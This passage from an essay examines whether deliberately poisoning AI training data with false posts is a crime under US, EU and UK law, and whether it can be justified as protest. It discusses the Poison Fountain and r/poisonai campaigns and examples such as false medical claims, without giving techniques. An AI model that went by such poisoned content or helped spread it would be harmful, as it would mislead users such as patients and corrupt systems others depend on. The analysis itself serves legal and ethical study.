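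*When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that a user who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions is bypassing a barrier. Posting a poisoned limerick does not bypass one. But the paper also suggests that the wording of a prompt can reveal intent, and this might apply to poisoned text too. A string of meaningless characters in a post would need explaining in a way that an ordinary rhyme would not.

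Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers knowingly unauthorised acts committed with intent to impair a computer or the reliability of its data, or with recklessness about doing so. A defendant could argue that the developer consented by choosing to collect the page. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), however, the High Court held that a company's consent to receive emails did not extend to a flood of them meant to disrupt its system. A prosecutor might argue that a crawler's operator likewise doesn't consent to sabotage, although Lennon sent his emails directly to the company rather than waiting for it to collect them.

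The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise serious, intentional interference with computer systems and data. Trying to make a model useless might qualify, but causing it to give one false answer about a village is unlikely to. The EU's AI Act requires developers, rather than people who post, to prevent and detect poisoning.

The table shows how these laws might apply to people with different levels of knowledge. Every entry is untested.

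| Person | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer who intends damage | Possible offence, if posting counts as transmission and caused the damage | Possible offence under national law, if the interference is serious | Possible offence, if the act was unauthorised |
| Knowing participant | Possible, if they also intended damage | Depends partly on national rules about helping with an offence | Possible, since recklessness may be enough |
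| Unwitting sharer | Very unlikely, without intent to damage | Very unlikely, without intent | Very unlikely, without knowing the act was unauthorised |

### Fraud and free speech

Fraud law fits paid promotion better than pranks. American wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. A company that plants false medical claims to sell a supplement might meet that test, but a Londoner who praises a mediocre steakhouse for fun would not. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 is broader. It covers false statements submitted to a machine, and intending to cause someone a financial loss can be enough, even without any gain. A saboteur who wanted an AI company to lose money might therefore be convicted if a court also found dishonesty. In the EU, fraud of this kind falls mainly under national law.

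All three legal systems protect jokes and political speech to some extent. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that a statement loses protection merely because it is false. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to knowingly send a false message, without a reasonable excuse, intending to cause non-trivial harm to its likely audience. Members of r/poisonai know their stories are false, but few seem to want to hurt their readers. It is unclear whether a chatbot's later users would count as part of the audience. European human rights law also protects satire, though governments may restrict speech to protect other people's rights, including their reputations.

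A public declaration like Poison Fountain's makes intent easier to prove, but the technique alone is weak evidence of it. For example, in *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime*, the Australian Federal Police describe developing a poisoning tool with the university to make it harder for criminals to turn people's pictures into deepfakes or abuse material.

### Poisoning as protest

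Three academics at Monash University argue in The Conversation that poisoning can be justified even if it is illegal. AI companies operate with governments' approval, but the academics point to threats to privacy, copyright and secure work. They argue that breaking the law can be legitimate when lawful practices cause serious injustice. They cite Rosa Parks, whose refusal to give up a bus seat led to a 13-month boycott, and the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". They also place poisoning in a tradition of workplace sabotage that includes hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls.

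One argument for them is about bargaining power. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a proposal by Northwestern University researchers to treat the public's data as a bargaining chip, since technology companies' algorithms depend on it. Many people acting together might make a difference to a company, even though one person leaving its platform does not.

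The comparison with Parks is weak in one respect, because she acted openly and was arrested. Rawls also held that civil disobedience is public and that protesters accept the legal consequences. Poison Fountain's members are anonymous, and according to Landymore, site owners can hide its links in their pages. Members of r/poisonai are more open about what they post, though most also use pseudonyms. Secret poisoning is closer to the hotel workers' sabotage, which left guests with salty coffee.

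The main objection to poisoning AI is that it may harm people the protesters are not targeting. TechRadar warns that the damage could reach systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies, which may rely on narrower datasets and have fewer security checks than the best-known chatbots. The protesters' main targets may therefore be better protected than the people who depend on smaller systems. The Monash academics accept part of this objection, acknowledging that users trust AI too much and that poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

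Poisoning may also fail as a protest. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that it counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. Wilkowski notes that people can bypass artists' protective tools with methods as simple as resizing an image, and argues that an effective protest would have to make AI useless for at least some important purposes. There is little sign so far that any public campaign has done this to a commercial model.

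The case for poisoning is strongest when artists alter their own pictures to stop others from imitating them, because most of the harm falls on people who use the pictures without permission. It is much weaker for false medical advice, which could harm patients who never agreed to take part in the protest. A campaigner could avoid hurting users by choosing a claim that nobody would act on, such as that a soy latte is three-bean soup, but such a claim would put little pressure on an AI company.
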